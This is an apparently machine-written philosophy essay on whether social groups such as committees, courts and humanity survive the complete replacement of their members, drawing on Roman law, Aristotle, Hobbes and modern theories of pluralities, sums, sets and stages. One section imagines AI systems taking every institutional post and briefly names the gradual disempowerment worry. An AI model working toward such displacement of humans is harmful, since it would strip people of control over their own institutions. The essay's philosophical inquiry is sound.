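# What social groups are, and whether one can survive the replacement of all its members

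## The puzzle of a group that outlives all its members

A social group is several individuals who count as one thing socially, such as a court, a club or a company. People speak of a group in the singular, as when they say the court ruled, the club owes money or the company bought a rival. Many groups outlast all their members. The Supreme Court of the United States first met in 1790, and all its original members are dead, but lawyers still cite its early rulings as rulings of the court that sits today.

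Turnover is the replacement of a group's members, and it is complete when no original member remains. Whether a group can survive complete turnover depends on what a group is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some hold that a group is simply its members. Others see it as a structured whole, as something held together by roles and rules, or as an agent with its own aims. The dispute belongs to social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what social things are. It has recently gained a new application because AI systems may come to hold many, perhaps all, of the places in human institutions. Would the group that began as humanity still exist then, or would something else have replaced it?

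### A committee of three

Even a committee of three can raise the problem. Ann, Bo and Cy run the allotments in a village. Ann chairs the meetings, Bo looks after the money and Cy keeps the minutes. Their rules say that when one of them leaves, the other two elect a replacement. In February the committee signs a five-year lease on a shed. In March Ann steps down, and Bo and Cy elect Dee. In June Bo moves away, and Cy and Dee elect Eli. In September Cy resigns, and Dee and Eli elect Fay.

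By October, Dee, Eli and Fay have replaced all the original members. The landlord sends the committee a bill for the shed, and they pay it, although none of them signed the lease. If asked why, they will probably answer that the committee signed it and that this is the same committee.

"The same" can mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* calls two things qualitatively identical when they exactly resemble each other. Numerical identity is being one thing rather than two. A pan that was cold this morning and is hot now has changed its qualities but is still numerically the same pan. John Locke writes in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, that a thing is that very thing and not another thing elsewhere, however alike the two may be. An allotment committee in the next village might have the same rules,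 number of seats and minutes, but it would be a different committee and would not owe the rent on the shed.

So the landlord cares about numerical identity, and resemblance is not enough. Someone can admit that the October committee looks just like the one that signed and still doubt that it is the same committee.

A persistence condition would settle the doubt. It states what must hold for a thing at one time to be the same thing as something at a later time. For a committee, one candidate is that it lasts exactly as long as the same people sit on it, in which case the original committee ended in March. Another is that it lasts as long as most of its members stay on at each change. The committee then survives to October, because two of the three members stayed on every time, but it would have ended if all three had left on the same evening. A third is that it lasts as long as the same rules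 are in force, whoever the members are and however they joined.

The difficulty is knowing what sort of thing a committee is, and so which changes it can survive. Identity itself is not mysterious. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher David Lewis's remark that nothing can ever fail to be identical to itself.

### The argument from turnover

The example yields a short argument.

1. The committee that meets in October is the committee that met in January.
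2. The people on it in October are not the people who were on it in January.
3. So the committee is not identical to the people on it.

Suppose the conclusion is false, and the committee is identical to the people on it. Then the committee in January is identical to Ann, Bo and Cy, and the committee in October is identical to Dee, Eli and Fay. By Step 1, the committee in January and the committee in October are the same committee. Things identical to the same thing are identical to each other, so Ann, Bo and Cy are identical to Dee, Eli and Fay, which contradicts Step 2.

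Making the identity temporary does not easily rescue the claim that a committee *is* its members. On this view, the committee was Ann, Bo and Cy in January and is Dee, Eli and Fay in October. The phrase "the members of the committee" does refer to different people at different dates, as "the tenant of number four" can, but this does not show that the committee itself is identical to different people at different dates. Ann, Bo and Cy still exist in October, when the committee meets without them. If they and the committee were one thing in January and are two things in October, then one thing has become two without dividing, which is hard to accept.

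Nobody seriously disputes step 2, since Dee is not Ann. The main accounts of groups disagree about step 1 and the conclusion, as follows.

Those who identify a group with its members have to reject step 1. They may mean that the group is a plurality, which is some things taken together that do not make up a further single thing. Or they may mean that it is a mereological sum, the one object that has certain parts and nothing else, however those parts are arranged. Either way, Ann's departure leaves a different plurality or sum, and talk of "the same committee" is a convenience, like saying that one catches the same bus every morning. This view is more plausible than it sounds, because an heir can owe a dead parent's debts without being the parent, and a new committee could likewise take over the old one's lease. The landlord's bill is therefore some evidence for step 1, but it does not come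 close to proving it.

A closely related view keeps step 1. On this view, the committee extends through time and consists of stages, which are momentary slices of the people who serve. The first stages are slices of Ann, Bo and Cy, and the last are slices of Dee, Eli and Fay. Someone who holds this view also accepts the conclusion, at least as worded, because no set of whole people is the committee, though the committee still contains nothing but parts of people's lives.

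Philosophers who take groups to be structured wholes, made of parts in a certain arrangement, accept both steps and the conclusion. So do those who think groups consist of roles, norms and recognition. A role is a position that different individuals can fill, so the role of chair remained after Ann left in March. Recognition is the acceptance, by members or outsiders, that the group exists and that its rules hold. Those who treat some groups as group agents, organised so that they have beliefs and aims of their own and act on them, also accept all three claims, because the aim of keeping the allotments open can outlast everyone who first had it.

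It is less clear whether step 1 is true if groups are based on joint commitment, a commitment that several parties make together and that none can cancel alone. Fay never made such a commitment with Ann, so the answer depends on whether a newcomer can join a commitment that others made before she came.

The argument is easiest to make about an organised group, one with internal roles and relations, such as a court, a team or this committee. The members of a feature group, such as left-handed people, belong because they share a feature. Nobody elects left-handed people, they have no seats to fill, and all of them are replaced every century or so without any handover. One can say that the left-handed people of 1800 and those of today are the same group, because the feature is the same. One can also say that there is no lasting group, only different people at different times who are alike in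 one respect. The choice makes very little practical difference, because left-handed people don't sign leases as a group. Step 1 is therefore much less secure here than it was for the committee. Families, nations and humanity are awkward cases because they have both a shared feature or descent and some organisation.

### Three old answers

Everything so far relies on step 1, and people had reasons for believing it long before there were companies. Some of the best reasons come from law, where much can depend on whether a body is still the same one that began a matter.

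According to an abstract for a lecture at the Collège de France, the Roman jurist P. Alfenus Varus, consul in 39 BC, was asked whether a jury remains the same jury, and the trial the same trial, if a few of the judges change. His answer survives in Justinian's *Digest* (5.1.76), the sixth-century compilation of Roman legal writing. Alfenus held that the court would stay the same even if every judge changed. He compared it to a legion that replaces its dead, a people a hundred years later, and a ship repaired so often that none of its original planks remains. He added that if new parts made a new thing, we ourselves would not be who we were a year ago, since our bodies constantly lose small particles and gain others. He concluded that a thing stays the same as long as its form does.

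The comparison with the human body is the strongest part of the argument. Anyone who denies step 1 has to explain why replacing parts ends a committee but does not end Ann. But the Greek theory that Alfenus drew on also suggests a reply. According to the Collège de France abstract, that theory divided bodies into unitary ones, such as a stone, bodies of connected elements, such as a ship, and bodies of separate elements that people conceive as one, such as a people. A court is of the third kind, since its parts do not touch and somebody has to think of them as one body. A sceptic can say that the court's survival is a fact about how Romans found it useful to talk, whereas Ann's is a fact about her. "Form" also needs explaining, since the form of a court is less obvious than the form of a ship.

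Aristotle had offered something more definite three centuries earlier, in *Politics*. When a democracy replaces an oligarchy or a tyranny, he noted, some people refuse to honour the old contracts, including debts, because they say the tyrant made them and the state did not. This dispute led him to ask what makes a state the same state or a different one. He thought place and population could not be the whole answer, because the two can be separated, with some of the inhabitants living in one place and some in another. He then considered whether a city stays the same as long as the same stock of people lives there, although individuals keep dying and being born, as a river stays the same while its water flows away.

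Aristotle preferred the view that a state is a partnership of citizens in a constitution, by which he meant the arrangement of its offices, above all the highest ones. If the constitution becomes different, so does the state. He compared this to a tragic chorus and a comic chorus, which are different choruses even if the same people sing in both. Likewise, the same notes make different scales in the Dorian and Phrygian modes. He concluded that whether a state remains the same depends chiefly on its constitution, even if its inhabitants are entirely different.

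This persistence condition implies that a city survives complete turnover of its citizens but not a revolution, even if all its citizens remain. Likewise, the arrival of Dee, Eli and Fay would not end the allotment committee, but Ann, Bo and Cy could have ended it by adopting thoroughly different rules. That second result is hard to believe of clubs, which often rewrite their rules and are generally thought to remain the same clubs. Aristotle's "chiefly" allows for some exceptions. He also added that whether a state ought to keep its engagements after a change of government is another question, so he would not have accepted the lease as the landlord's proof of step 1.

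Thomas Hobbes, in *Elements of Philosophy* (1655), considered three opinions about what makes a thing the same over time and found a fault in each. If it is sameness of matter, the man who sins is not the man whom the judge later punishes, because bodies are always changing. A city that makes a law in one age and repeals it in another would also not be the same city, which would throw all civil rights into confusion. If it is sameness of form, there could be two ships of Theseus. The owners might replace every plank in turn while somebody keeps the old planks and reassembles them in the original order. Both ships would then have a claim to be the original, but two ships cannot be one ship. If it is sameness of every quality, a man who stands up is no longer the same man.

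Hobbes concluded that whether something is still the same depends on the name under which we ask about it. Some names stand for matter, so the water that was in the sea is the same water when it is in a cloud. Others stand for a source of motion. A river is the same if it flows from the same spring, and a city is the same if its acts proceed continually from the same institution, "whether the men be the same or no". Hobbes counted a ship as matter in a certain shape, so he held that a ship with all its planks replaced is numerically another ship. He thus agreed with Alfenus about groups but rejected one of the comparisons Alfenus had used to support the verdict. This seems an improvement, because the case for the city no longer depends on whether a ship survives the replacement of its planks.

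Hobbes's condition also differs from Aristotle's. It depends on where the city's acts come from, so a city can change its laws a good deal and remain the same city, as long as the changes come from the same institution. Dee, Eli and Fay meet the condition easily, because each of them took a seat under the rules that Ann, Bo and Cy worked by. But the passage gives no test for when an institution is the same one, so the question about the city now arises about the institution. Hobbes also allowed that a river could remain the same if something other than water flowed from its spring, though when he discussed the city he spoke only of men.

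Later courts have reasoned much as he did. In 1836 the Supreme Court of Alabama had to decide whether a circuit court could give a judgment against a prisoner that it should have given in its previous term. The Supreme Court held that a circuit court is always the same court, although different judges may sit at different terms, because its power comes from the constitution and does not depend on any one judge's commission.

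Who the members are can still matter even when the court stays the same. In the United States, a man accused of murder gave up his right to a jury and agreed to have three judges, whose names he knew, decide his case. They sentenced him to death. By the time he won a further resentencing, all three had died or retired, and three new judges sentenced him to death again. In 2024 the federal Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the sentence by nine votes to six, on the view that the law treats judges as interchangeable. The dissenters argued that he had given up a jury for those three judges in particular. Their argument doesn't require that the court had become a different one, because a person can agree to be judged by Ann, Bo and Cy without agreeing to be judged by whoever replaces them on the same committee.

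### What an account has to explain

Turnover of members is one test of an account of groups, and the old texts already contain most of the other tests. An account does well on a test if it provides a definite answer that fits how people treat groups, or a good reason to think people are mistaken.

The turnover test concerns whether a group can survive the loss of all its members and, if so, under what condition. How the members leave matters. Ann, Bo and Cy left one at a time and helped choose their successors, which an account may treat differently from a mass resignation.

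A second test concerns two groups with the same members. Aristotle's choruses are an example, but the two groups can also exist at the same time. Suppose that in January Ann, Bo and Cy were also the village quiz team. If the committee and the team are each just those three people, the committee is the team. But the committee has a lease and the team doesn't, and the team could break up without affecting the allotments. Gabriel Uzquiano's well-known modern puzzle of this kind concerns the Supreme Court and its justices. Because this test doesn't depend on the passage of time, it applies even to those who are willing to reject step 1.

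Sometimes all of a group's members leave before anyone replaces them. If all three committee members resign in December and the villagers elect three new ones under the old rules in March, the committee may have existed in January and February with nobody on it, it may have stopped existing and started again, or the March committee may be a new one with the old name. Hobbes requires a city's acts to proceed "continually" from its institution, which suggests that a city would cease to exist if it went long enough without acting. The Alabama judges said that a court's power is always the same while there are judges to exercise it, which leaves open what happens when there are none.

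The last test, adapted from the ship of Theseus, is a split. In October Ann, Bo and Cy, who have all been off the committee for weeks or months, meet in Bo's kitchen, resume their old jobs and announce that they are the allotment committee. Dee, Eli and Fay say the same of themselves. At most one of these claims is true, because two committees cannot both be identical to one. Anyone who identifies the January committee with its three members has to accept Ann, Bo and Cy's claim. Hobbes's condition favours Dee, Eli and Fay, who got their seats under the rules. But if the rules are in dispute and two factions each hold an election that can be defended under them, the condition cannot decide between the resulting committees. Both trace their acts to the same institution, so another criterion is needed.

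### Four cases with AI members

The same questions arise if some of the newcomers are AI systems (here, software that can do a member's work). Four cases cover most of the possibilities.

- Mixed membership: AI systems hold some of the places and humans hold the rest. Dee and Eli elect an AI system when Fay leaves, and the committee then has two human members and one artificial one.
- Gradual full replacement by AI: AI systems take over the places a few at a time, and at each change most of the existing members stay on, until no human member remains.
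- Sudden full replacement by AI: all the human members go at once and AI systems fill every place together, so that no AI member has ever served beside a human one.
- AI running the institutions while humans live on outside them: AI systems hold the posts in the courts, companies and governments. The humans are alive, and there may be a great many of them, but they hold none of those posts.

For a committee, the fourth case can follow from either gradual or sudden full replacement, since the former members may simply go home. For humanity, full replacement of either kind means that no humans remain in the group, whereas in the fourth case humans remain but have lost their places in the bodies that organise their common life. This outcome is central to the gradual disempowerment argument, the worry that people could lose their influence step by step without any single moment of takeover.

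The definitions specify who does a member's work and how the change comes about, but not whether doing that work makes an AI system a member.

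## Groups as their members: pluralities, sums, sets and stages

The simplest accounts of a committee construct it from its members alone. Everyone already accepts that Ann, Bo and Cy exist, so these accounts leave no extra object to explain. The difficulty is turnover, because the committee still seems to exist after all three have been replaced.

If a committee is made up of its members, it might be just those people, or one large object that has them as parts. It might also be a set of some kind, or a series of momentary slices of people. Philosophers who choose differently mostly agree about what exists. Hawley points out in *Social Mereology* that all sides accept that the people and the sets of people exist, and that few explicitly deny that the large object does. They disagree about which of these has the features of a committee, such as owing rent on a shed.

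### The committee as several people

In *Groups as Pluralities*, Horden and López de Sa (2020) claim that the Supreme Court of the United States is nine people, not a single thing. On their view, "the Supreme Court" is grammatically singular but refers to several things. English also has the opposite mismatch, since "scissors" is grammatically plural but refers to one tool.

Most philosophers deny that groups are pluralities, often because of a version of the argument from turnover, which is that groups can change their members but pluralities can't. Pagano (2023) sets out this argument in order to attack it.

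Horden and López de Sa reply that the name of a group works like a title. When they wrote, John Roberts was the Chief Justice, yet "The Chief Justice used to be someone else" was true and "John Roberts used to be someone else" was false. This is because the title picks out different people at different times, while the name always picks out Roberts. Similarly, "the committee used to include Ann" is true in October because "the committee" picked out Ann, Bo and Cy in January. The committee can still be Dee, Eli and Fay in October, even though "Dee, Eli and Fay used to include Ann" is false.

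This explains how people can speak truly about a changing committee even though no single thing has changed its members. It does not make the January committee identical to the October committee, and Horden and López de Sa recognize that this is a problem, because people say that the same group ruled on *Dred Scott* in 1857 and on *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. They answer that "the same" sometimes means the same type. Someone can point at two apples in turn and say that this is the same fruit as that. Likewise, they suggest, the House of Representatives impeached the same elected official, the President, in 1998 and in 2019.

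The example of the two presidents is clever, but it also shows a problem with the view. Anyone who heard the remark without the names would think that one man had gone through it twice, and would feel tricked on learning about Clinton and Trump. Few people feel tricked when they learn that no judge sat on both of the Court's cases. The type also has to be narrow. By most standards the next village's allotment committee is of the same type, yet it owes this landlord nothing. The type would have to be something like "committee that succeeds the one founded in this village", and what counts as succeeding it is the original question about persistence.

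The lease shows how far the plural view departs from ordinary thinking. Suppose that Ann, Bo and Cy are still the village quiz team in October. On this view, the people who signed the lease are now the quiz team, and the committee is Dee, Eli and Fay, who signed nothing. The landlord can still bill these three, but only because the debt goes with the position, as a president's duties pass to the next president.

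The quiz team also supports the other common objection, that two groups can have the same members at the same time, whereas the same people are always the same plurality. Horden and López de Sa answer that this reasoning would also count one person as two. If the Chief Justice also headed a special committee on judicial ethics, the two posts would have different powers, but nobody would conclude that two people held them. They think we are tempted to distinguish the groups because we confuse misleading remarks with false ones. If the nine judges also made up the ethics committee and were hearing an appeal, "The ethics committee is in session" would be true, but it would wrongly suggest that they were discussing judicial ethics. They add that "the Supreme Court" sometimes refers to a role instead of to people, as in the statement that the Court has the power to interpret the Constitution.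 The Court's role differs from the committee's, but roles do not vote or rule on cases.

On the plural view, then, the quiz team signed the lease. That sounds odd, but not much odder than saying that the goalkeeper took out a mortgage when he did so as a husband. The plural view therefore handles groups with the same members quite well, but its weakness is still turnover in membership.

There are two ways to relax the view's requirement that a group keep the same members. One is to question whether a plurality's members have to be fixed. *We belong together?* (2016) does this. It seems a truism that a plurality just is its members, but according to the paper, it is less obvious than it looks that the members therefore cannot change. The paper suggests that logicians first need to understand better what plural expressions do in a language. This doubt falls well short of showing that some people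 could be Ann, Bo and Cy in January and Dee, Eli and Fay in October.

Pagano's approach is more constructive. Pagano argues that individuals are a group when they belong to a kind, such as philosophy departments or baseball teams, and do what defines that kind within a wider social system. This leaves open whether a group is one thing or many. According to Pagano, the standard objections succeed only against a naive plural view that ignores what groups do. But if what people do makes them a group, it presumably also helps to determine whether the people in October are the same group as the people in January. This makes Pagano's version harder to refute, but it also means that the members alone don't determine whether the group is the same.

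Treating every plurality as an object also leads to a logical paradox, which Wilhelm describes in *Pluralities, Counterparts, and Groups*. Suppose that for any things there is one object, the group of those things, and that different things always make different groups. Some groups are not among their own members, as the group of Ann, Bo and Cy is not Ann, Bo or Cy. Now consider the group of all such groups. If it is one of its own members, then it isn't, because it includes only groups that are not their own members. If it isn't one of its own members, then it meets the condition for membership, and so it is. The supposition must be false. The plural view avoids the paradox because it never makes one object out of several people. But so does any theory on which only some collections of people form a group, so the paradox is not an argument against those theories.

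### The committee as one large object

Hawley thinks that a committee is a material object and that its members are among its parts. These parts are scattered, and more widely after a meeting than during it. She observes that a book group can fit into a kitchen, make enough noise to wake the baby, and have prestige in the village. These descriptions all seem to apply to the same thing. If the group is a material object, it is easy to explain how it can be loud.

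Mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, gives this an exact form. An object is the sum of some things if each of them is a part of it and every part of it overlaps at least one of them, where two things overlap if they have a part in common. *Different Theories of Parts* (2024) includes the principle that things have at most one sum. Classical mereology also includes extensionality:

If x and y have exactly the same parts, then x is y.

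Suppose the January committee is the sum of Ann, Bo and Cy, and that a sum keeps the same parts for as long as it exists. That sum still exists in October, although Bo has moved away and none of the three is on the committee. It would be the same object even if the village had dug up the allotments. So the October committee is a different object, and the sum that signed the lease stopped being a committee in March.

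Hawley rejects the assumption that a sum must keep its parts. Dogs and mountains change their parts all the time, yet nobody concludes that a dog's cells are not parts of it. She uses "part" in that ordinary, flexible sense, and complains that critics read her as using a stricter one.

Flexibility is hard to reconcile with extensionality. In January the committee and the sum of Ann, Bo and Cy have the same parts, so they are one object. In October the committee has Dee as a part and the sum of Ann, Bo and Cy does not, so they are two. The neatest solution is to treat the committee as extended in time as well as in space. It then shares its January portion with those three people and differs from them later, as two roads can share a bridge. Hawley says her own tastes include both this picture, called four-dimensionalism, and extensionality, but she allows that others may combine her view with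 a different theory of objects.

Hawley treats groups with the same members much as Horden and López de Sa do. Two Massachusetts transport boards have the same members, but one could meet on Mondays and the other on Tuesdays. If the boards were one object, it would then seem both to meet on Mondays and not to. Hawley compares this to the case of Boris Johnson, who was both Mayor of London and a Member of Parliament for most of 2015. He was one man, who answered questions in the London Assembly *as* mayor but not as a Member of Parliament. Similarly, one object meets as the first board on Mondays and as the second on Tuesdays.

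Some philosophers give up extensionality and say that two objects can have all the same parts at once, as a statue and the lump of clay it is made from may. Hawley reasonably replies that they would then have to recognise a mayor and a Member of Parliament as two further objects, each in the same place as Johnson.

But the comparison with Johnson raises a difficulty for anyone who thinks groups can survive turnover. When his term ended in 2016, another man became mayor, and nobody thinks the mayor survived by becoming someone else. If a committee is related to its members as the mayor is to Johnson, a complete change of members replaces the committee with a different one. Four-dimensionalism removes some of the difficulty. The committee and the quiz team have different members from March onwards, so on this view they are different objects that overlap in January. The comparison with Johnson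 is then needed only for groups that share all their members for as long as they exist.

### Whether members are parts

According to Hawley, David-Hillel Ruben's "Social Wholes and Parts" (1983) drove this view out of the literature for a couple of decades. Ruben concluded that people are not parts of social entities. One of his arguments relies on the transitivity of parthood: if x is part of y and y is part of z, then x is part of z. Simon Le Bon belongs to the band Duran Duran, but if he is part of the band, then so is his nose, because it is part of him. Gabriel Uzquiano later raised the same objection using Justice Breyer's arm and the Supreme Court.

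Hawley accepts the conclusion about the nose. Breyer's arm is obviously not a *member* of the Court, since it has no vote, but it is much less obvious that the arm isn't a part. She says the most plausible answer to how many arms were parts of a nine-member court would be eighteen, not zero. Her view then requires only that every member of a group is also part of it for as long as the membership lasts.

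Not every part of a group is a member of it. Ann's elbow is part of the committee but is not on it. According to Hawley, each group's rules determine which of its parts are members. She compares this with a dog, which has both a heart and a molecule as parts, though only the heart is an organ. Explaining why is a task for physiology rather than metaphysics.

The Institute of Philosophy in London admits both individual philosophers and whole university departments. To find out whether a professor is a member because the professor's department is, Hawley says, one looks at the institute's website. The answer is no, but the institute could have adopted a different rule. For informal groups, such questions may have no answer. Hawley imagines twins who attend a book group on alternate occasions, share one copy of the book and pay one share of the birthday presents. They could count as two members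 or as one, and the group may decide.

Others defend the transitivity of parthood by distinguishing parts from direct parts. Ann's elbow is a direct part of Ann, and Ann is a direct part of the committee, but the elbow is not a direct part of the committee. Only direct parthood fails to be transitive here, so the example is no objection to the transitivity of parthood.

Ruben also argued from location that the Red Cross is not a sum of people. On this argument, the Red Cross is at its headquarters at night, even if nobody is there, and not in its employees' bedrooms, where a sum of people would be. Hawley answers that individuals also have official addresses. A voter may be abroad on election day, and a person can owe tax in a country where she isn't, but nobody infers that the taxpayer is a separate object located there. In her view, the Red Cross is wherever its people are, and "located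 at headquarters" describes a legal or social relation to a building.

These replies show that members *can* be parts, but not that a group is only its members, because it is rules that make Ann a member and her elbow not, and the rules are not among the people in the sum. Horden and López de Sa see this as a reason to prefer their own view, on which being a member is simply being one of the people. But their view has trouble with groups of groups. If the committee belongs to a county federation of allotment committees, that doesn't make Ann a member of the federation, yet the federation seems to be just a lot of people like her. Wilhelm deals with this by allowing pluralities of pluralities, so that the committee is one of the things in the federation and Ann is not. Logicians disagree about whether talk of pluralities of pluralities makes sense.

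Philosophers still disagree about whether groups are genuine wholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mereology lists defenders of the view that they are, from Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam in 1958 to Hawley and later writers, and notes that other philosophers understand membership differently.

### The committee as a set

Treating a group as a set makes membership easy to explain, because sets have members. But an ordinary set cannot change its members. By the axiom of extensionality, sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. So {Ann, Bo, Cy} and {Bo, Cy, Dee} are different sets, and neither changed when Dee joined in March. Costigan (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Organized Groups*, adds that sets, as mathematicians understand them, are eternal. If the committee were a set, it would have existed before there were allotments. Costigan knows of nobody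 who believes that a group is simply the set of its current members.

Nikk Effingham, whose theory Costigan explains, chose a more complicated set. It contains the group's whole history of membership, along with the histories it might have had. For the way things actually went, the allotment committee would include this:

{⟨January, {Ann, Bo, Cy}⟩, ⟨April, {Bo, Cy, Dee}⟩, ⟨July, {Cy, Dee, Eli}⟩, ⟨October, {Dee, Eli, Fay}⟩}

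Each item in angle brackets is an ordered pair of a date and the set of people on the committee then. A full version would have an entry for every moment. Effingham pairs each list with a possible world, meaning a complete way things could go. He pairs this list with the actual world, another with a world where Ann never stepped down, and so on for every possibility. The group is the set of all these pairs of worlds and lists.

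Ann is not a member of this set in the mathematical sense, because only pairs are. She is a member of the committee in January because January's entry contains her. The set itself never changes. The committee changes its members only in the sense that the set pairs different people with different dates.

This handles most of the usual cases. The committee and the quiz team have different entries for April, so they are different sets. Even if their members had always been the same, Ann could have left one without leaving the other, so their lists for other worlds would differ. On this view, groups are identical only if they must have the same members. Hawley mentions committees on which everyone sits by virtue of some other office, and two such committees might necessarily have the same members.

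The theory also allows for a committee with no members, by pairing a date with the empty set. The view that groups are sums can't allow this, since there is no sum of no things, and a plural view can allow it only if there are empty pluralities, which logicians often deny.

It is harder to believe that a set signed the lease. Horden and López de Sa object that the set view has trouble explaining how groups have locations and cause things. A defender can reply that a set is wherever its members are, but the members of Effingham's set are pairs, each of a world and a list, and it isn't clear where those would be.

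A deeper problem is that we can't learn from such a list whether a committee survived the replacement of its members. With only the six people in the example, committees of three, and the four dates in the list, there are 20 possible memberships at each date, and so 20⁴, or 160,000, possible lists for the actual world. One has Ann, Bo and Cy at all four dates. Another starts with Ann, Bo and Cy and has Dee, Eli and Fay from April onwards. All of these lists exist as sets, and nothing in set theory picks out the right one. To pick it out, we must already know whether the committee survived complete turnover.

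### The committee as a series of stages

Copp (1984), in *What Collectives Are*, proposed that a collective is the mereological sum of temporal stages of persons, where a "unity relation" links the stages. He admitted that this was not common sense, but he doubted that any adequate account could be.

Here are the stages of the committee at four dates, beside those of a quiz team that keeps its original players.

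| Date | Stages in the committee | Stages in the quiz team |
|---|---|---|
| January | Ann, Bo, Cy | Ann, Bo, Cy |
| April | Bo, Cy, Dee | Ann, Bo, Cy |
| July | Cy, Dee, Eli | Ann, Bo, Cy |
| October | Dee, Eli, Fay | Ann, Bo, Cy |

The committee is the sum of everything in the middle column, together with its stages at the moments in between. It lasts from January to October because it has parts at both times, although no one remains a member throughout. The committee and the quiz team are different sums that share a January stage but have different later stages, so nothing has to be one thing in January and two in October.

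But the 160,000 lists are still there, now as sums of stages. One consists of Ann, Bo and Cy in January and Dee, Eli and Fay in October, with Ann, Dee and Fay in between for no reason. As Hawley, in *Sticking Stages Together*, says of objects in general, only some collections of stages correspond to the careers of everyday things. Something has to separate the career of a committee from a random series of villagers, and in Copp's theory this is the unity relation. Call it R. Then the persistence condition is:

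The committee that meets at one time is the committee that meets at another if and only if R links their stages.

Whether the committee survives depends on what R is. If R requires the same people, the committee ended in March. If R requires only shared members, the committee may have lasted, but only if a chain of overlapping memberships is enough. January shares Cy with July, and July shares Dee and Eli with October, but January shares nobody with October. On this view, a slow turnover preserves the committee where a sudden one might not. If R is succession under the same rules, the speed of turnover makes no difference. If R is sameness of structure, the committee lasts as long as its arrangement of posts does.

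All of these relations are compatible with the claim that a committee is a sum of stages, but they lead to different verdicts about the same stages. Saying that a group consists of stages therefore doesn't settle whether any group survives complete turnover. The relations that best fit ordinary judgements about committees, such as succession under rules, also involve something besides the members. An account that uses these relations still treats committees as made up only of people, but it needs more than the people to explain how committees survive.

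Isaac Wilhelm has defended two theories in this area, and their names are confusing. In *The Stage Theory of Groups* (2020) he took a group to be a fusion, or sum, of group-stages, each of which is a plurality of individuals at a world and a time. This is close to Copp's view, except that a group-stage already consists of several individuals taken together. Wilhelm later called the name unwise, because philosophers of material objects usually use "stage theory" for a different view, on which an ordinary object such as a chair *is* a momentary stage. On that view, what people call the chair's past is the existence of other stages suitably related to it.

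His later theory applies that idea to groups, treating a group as a plurality at a single time. Groups are identical only if they have the same members and exist at the same time. Taken literally, this condition implies that no committee lasts even through one meeting.

Wilhelm uses counterparts to explain how ordinary statements about a group's past can be true. A counterpart of the October committee at an earlier time is a group that existed then and resembled the October committee at least as much as any other group did. "The committee signed the lease" is true in October if a counterpart of the October committee signed it at some earlier time. In February, Ann, Bo and Cy held the same offices and looked after the same allotments as Dee, Eli and Fay do in October, so they count as a counterpart and the sentence is true.

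What counts as resemblance depends on the conversation. If someone asks in October how Dee, Eli and Fay have got on over the years, the most similar group in January may well be Dee, Eli and Fay themselves, even though none of them was on any committee then. Wilhelm also doubts that resemblance between groups has to come from resemblance between their members. He suggests that a Supreme Court with eight equal judges could be a counterpart of the real one, although nobody on it corresponds to the Chief Justice. A group can therefore survive complete turnover, as long as the earlier and later groups are alike in the way that matters in the conversation.

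The same device covers groups with the same members. If a Dungeons and Dragons group and a cycling group consist of the same people, they are strictly one plurality. But the two names call to mind different resemblances, so there is a possible situation in which the people who best match the fantasy players hate the outdoors and the people who best match the cyclists don't. On Wilhelm's account, this makes it true in ordinary English that the groups are distinct. He is not sure this is the best solution, and he finds his earlier theory, on which such groups can be distinct in the strictest sense, attractive in some ways.

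Whether any of this amounts to persistence is open to question. *Can I be an instantaneous stage and yet persist through time?* (2008) raises this objection to stage theory in general. If a persisting object is identical to an instantaneous stage, then whatever is true of one is true of the other, so the stage must be both instantaneous and persisting. The paper allows that stage theorists can arrange this, but argues that it requires too many different concepts of persistence. The objection is serious for the allotment committee, because the landlord wanted to know whether this was numerically the committee that signed. On Wilhelm's later theory, the landlord can truly say in English that the committee signed, even though the group that signed was, strictly, another group. On Wilhelm's earlier theory and on Copp's, it is numerically the same committee, provided that R is in place.

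Wilhelm also accepts a very wide range of groups. He counts a trout and a turkey as a group, and likewise the blue-eyed people now living in New Hampshire or Nevada. He argues that no boundary in the world separates the bunches people call groups from the others, and that people once overlooked groups they now find important. *How Group Lives Go Well* (2025) holds instead that a group has a function, and that without one it would be unclear how groups differ from mere aggregates. The two views need not conflict, since Wilhelm could grant that only a few of his groups are social groups. But something would still have to distinguish those few, and being some things at a time does not, because it is true of the trout and the turkey as well as the Supreme Court.

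### Surviving turnover with members who are not human

The accounts differ a good deal on what kind of complete turnover a group could survive, and less on what can be a member.

| A group is | Condition for surviving complete turnover | What it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| several people and no further thing | none; only the name passes to the new members | anything one can refer to along with other things |
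| a sum with fixed parts | none; the first departure ends it | any objects |
| a sum of stages | the linking relation holds between old and new stages | on Copp's wording, stages of persons |
| a set of dated memberships | the new members appear on the right list | anything that can belong to a set |
| a plurality at one time | strictly none; in ordinary talk, a similar enough counterpart | anything at all |

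The logic of pluralities, sums and sets applies equally to humans and other things. Wilhelm's examples of groups include breakfast cereal in a bowl and pigeons under a road. So a committee of two humans and an AI system, or of three AI systems, raises no new problem for these theories. Sums do raise a small question, because Hawley's groups are material objects and software is not obviously one. Perhaps the machines that run the software would be the part.

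A group can have parts that are not members, however. Hawley thinks that a corporation or university may include its buildings and equipment, and that a group might begin with only people and later include other things. An AI system could be part of the allotment committee in that way, as a filing cabinet could, without having a vote. For her, it would be a member only if the committee's rules or practice made it one, and she gives no reason why they couldn't. The Institute of Philosophy has departments as members, which are not human beings, and she cites Effingham's suggestion that a sports team might have an animal mascot as a member.

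Copp's formulation is the exception because it mentions persons. If an AI system isn't a person, then electing one in Fay's place adds no stage to the committee, which continues as Dee and Eli. When they leave too, the committee has no further stages and ends, even if three AI systems go on collecting the rents. But the restriction to persons doesn't follow from the idea of a sum or of a unity relation. Someone could replace "persons" with "members" and keep the rest of the theory. The committee would then continue if R linked the last human stages to the first artificial ones.

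On Wilhelm's later theory, whether the committee has survived can depend on the question being asked. Three AI systems that hold the same offices under the same rules might be the right counterpart of the old committee when the landlord asks who owes the rent, but might not be when an old friend of Ann's asks what has become of the committee she used to have tea with.

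## Groups as structured wholes

Suppose the committee that pays the rent in October is strictly the one that signed the lease in February, and isn't a sum of momentary slices of people. Then it must consist of different people at different times. Ordinary objects seem to be like this. A car can get new tyres, a new engine and new doors without becoming a different car. It is more than a collection of parts, since the same parts spread over a garage floor can't be driven. Philosophers who regard groups as structured wholes think a committee is much the same sort of thing, with people as its parts and relations such as electing and reporting holding them together.

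### The Supreme Court and its justices

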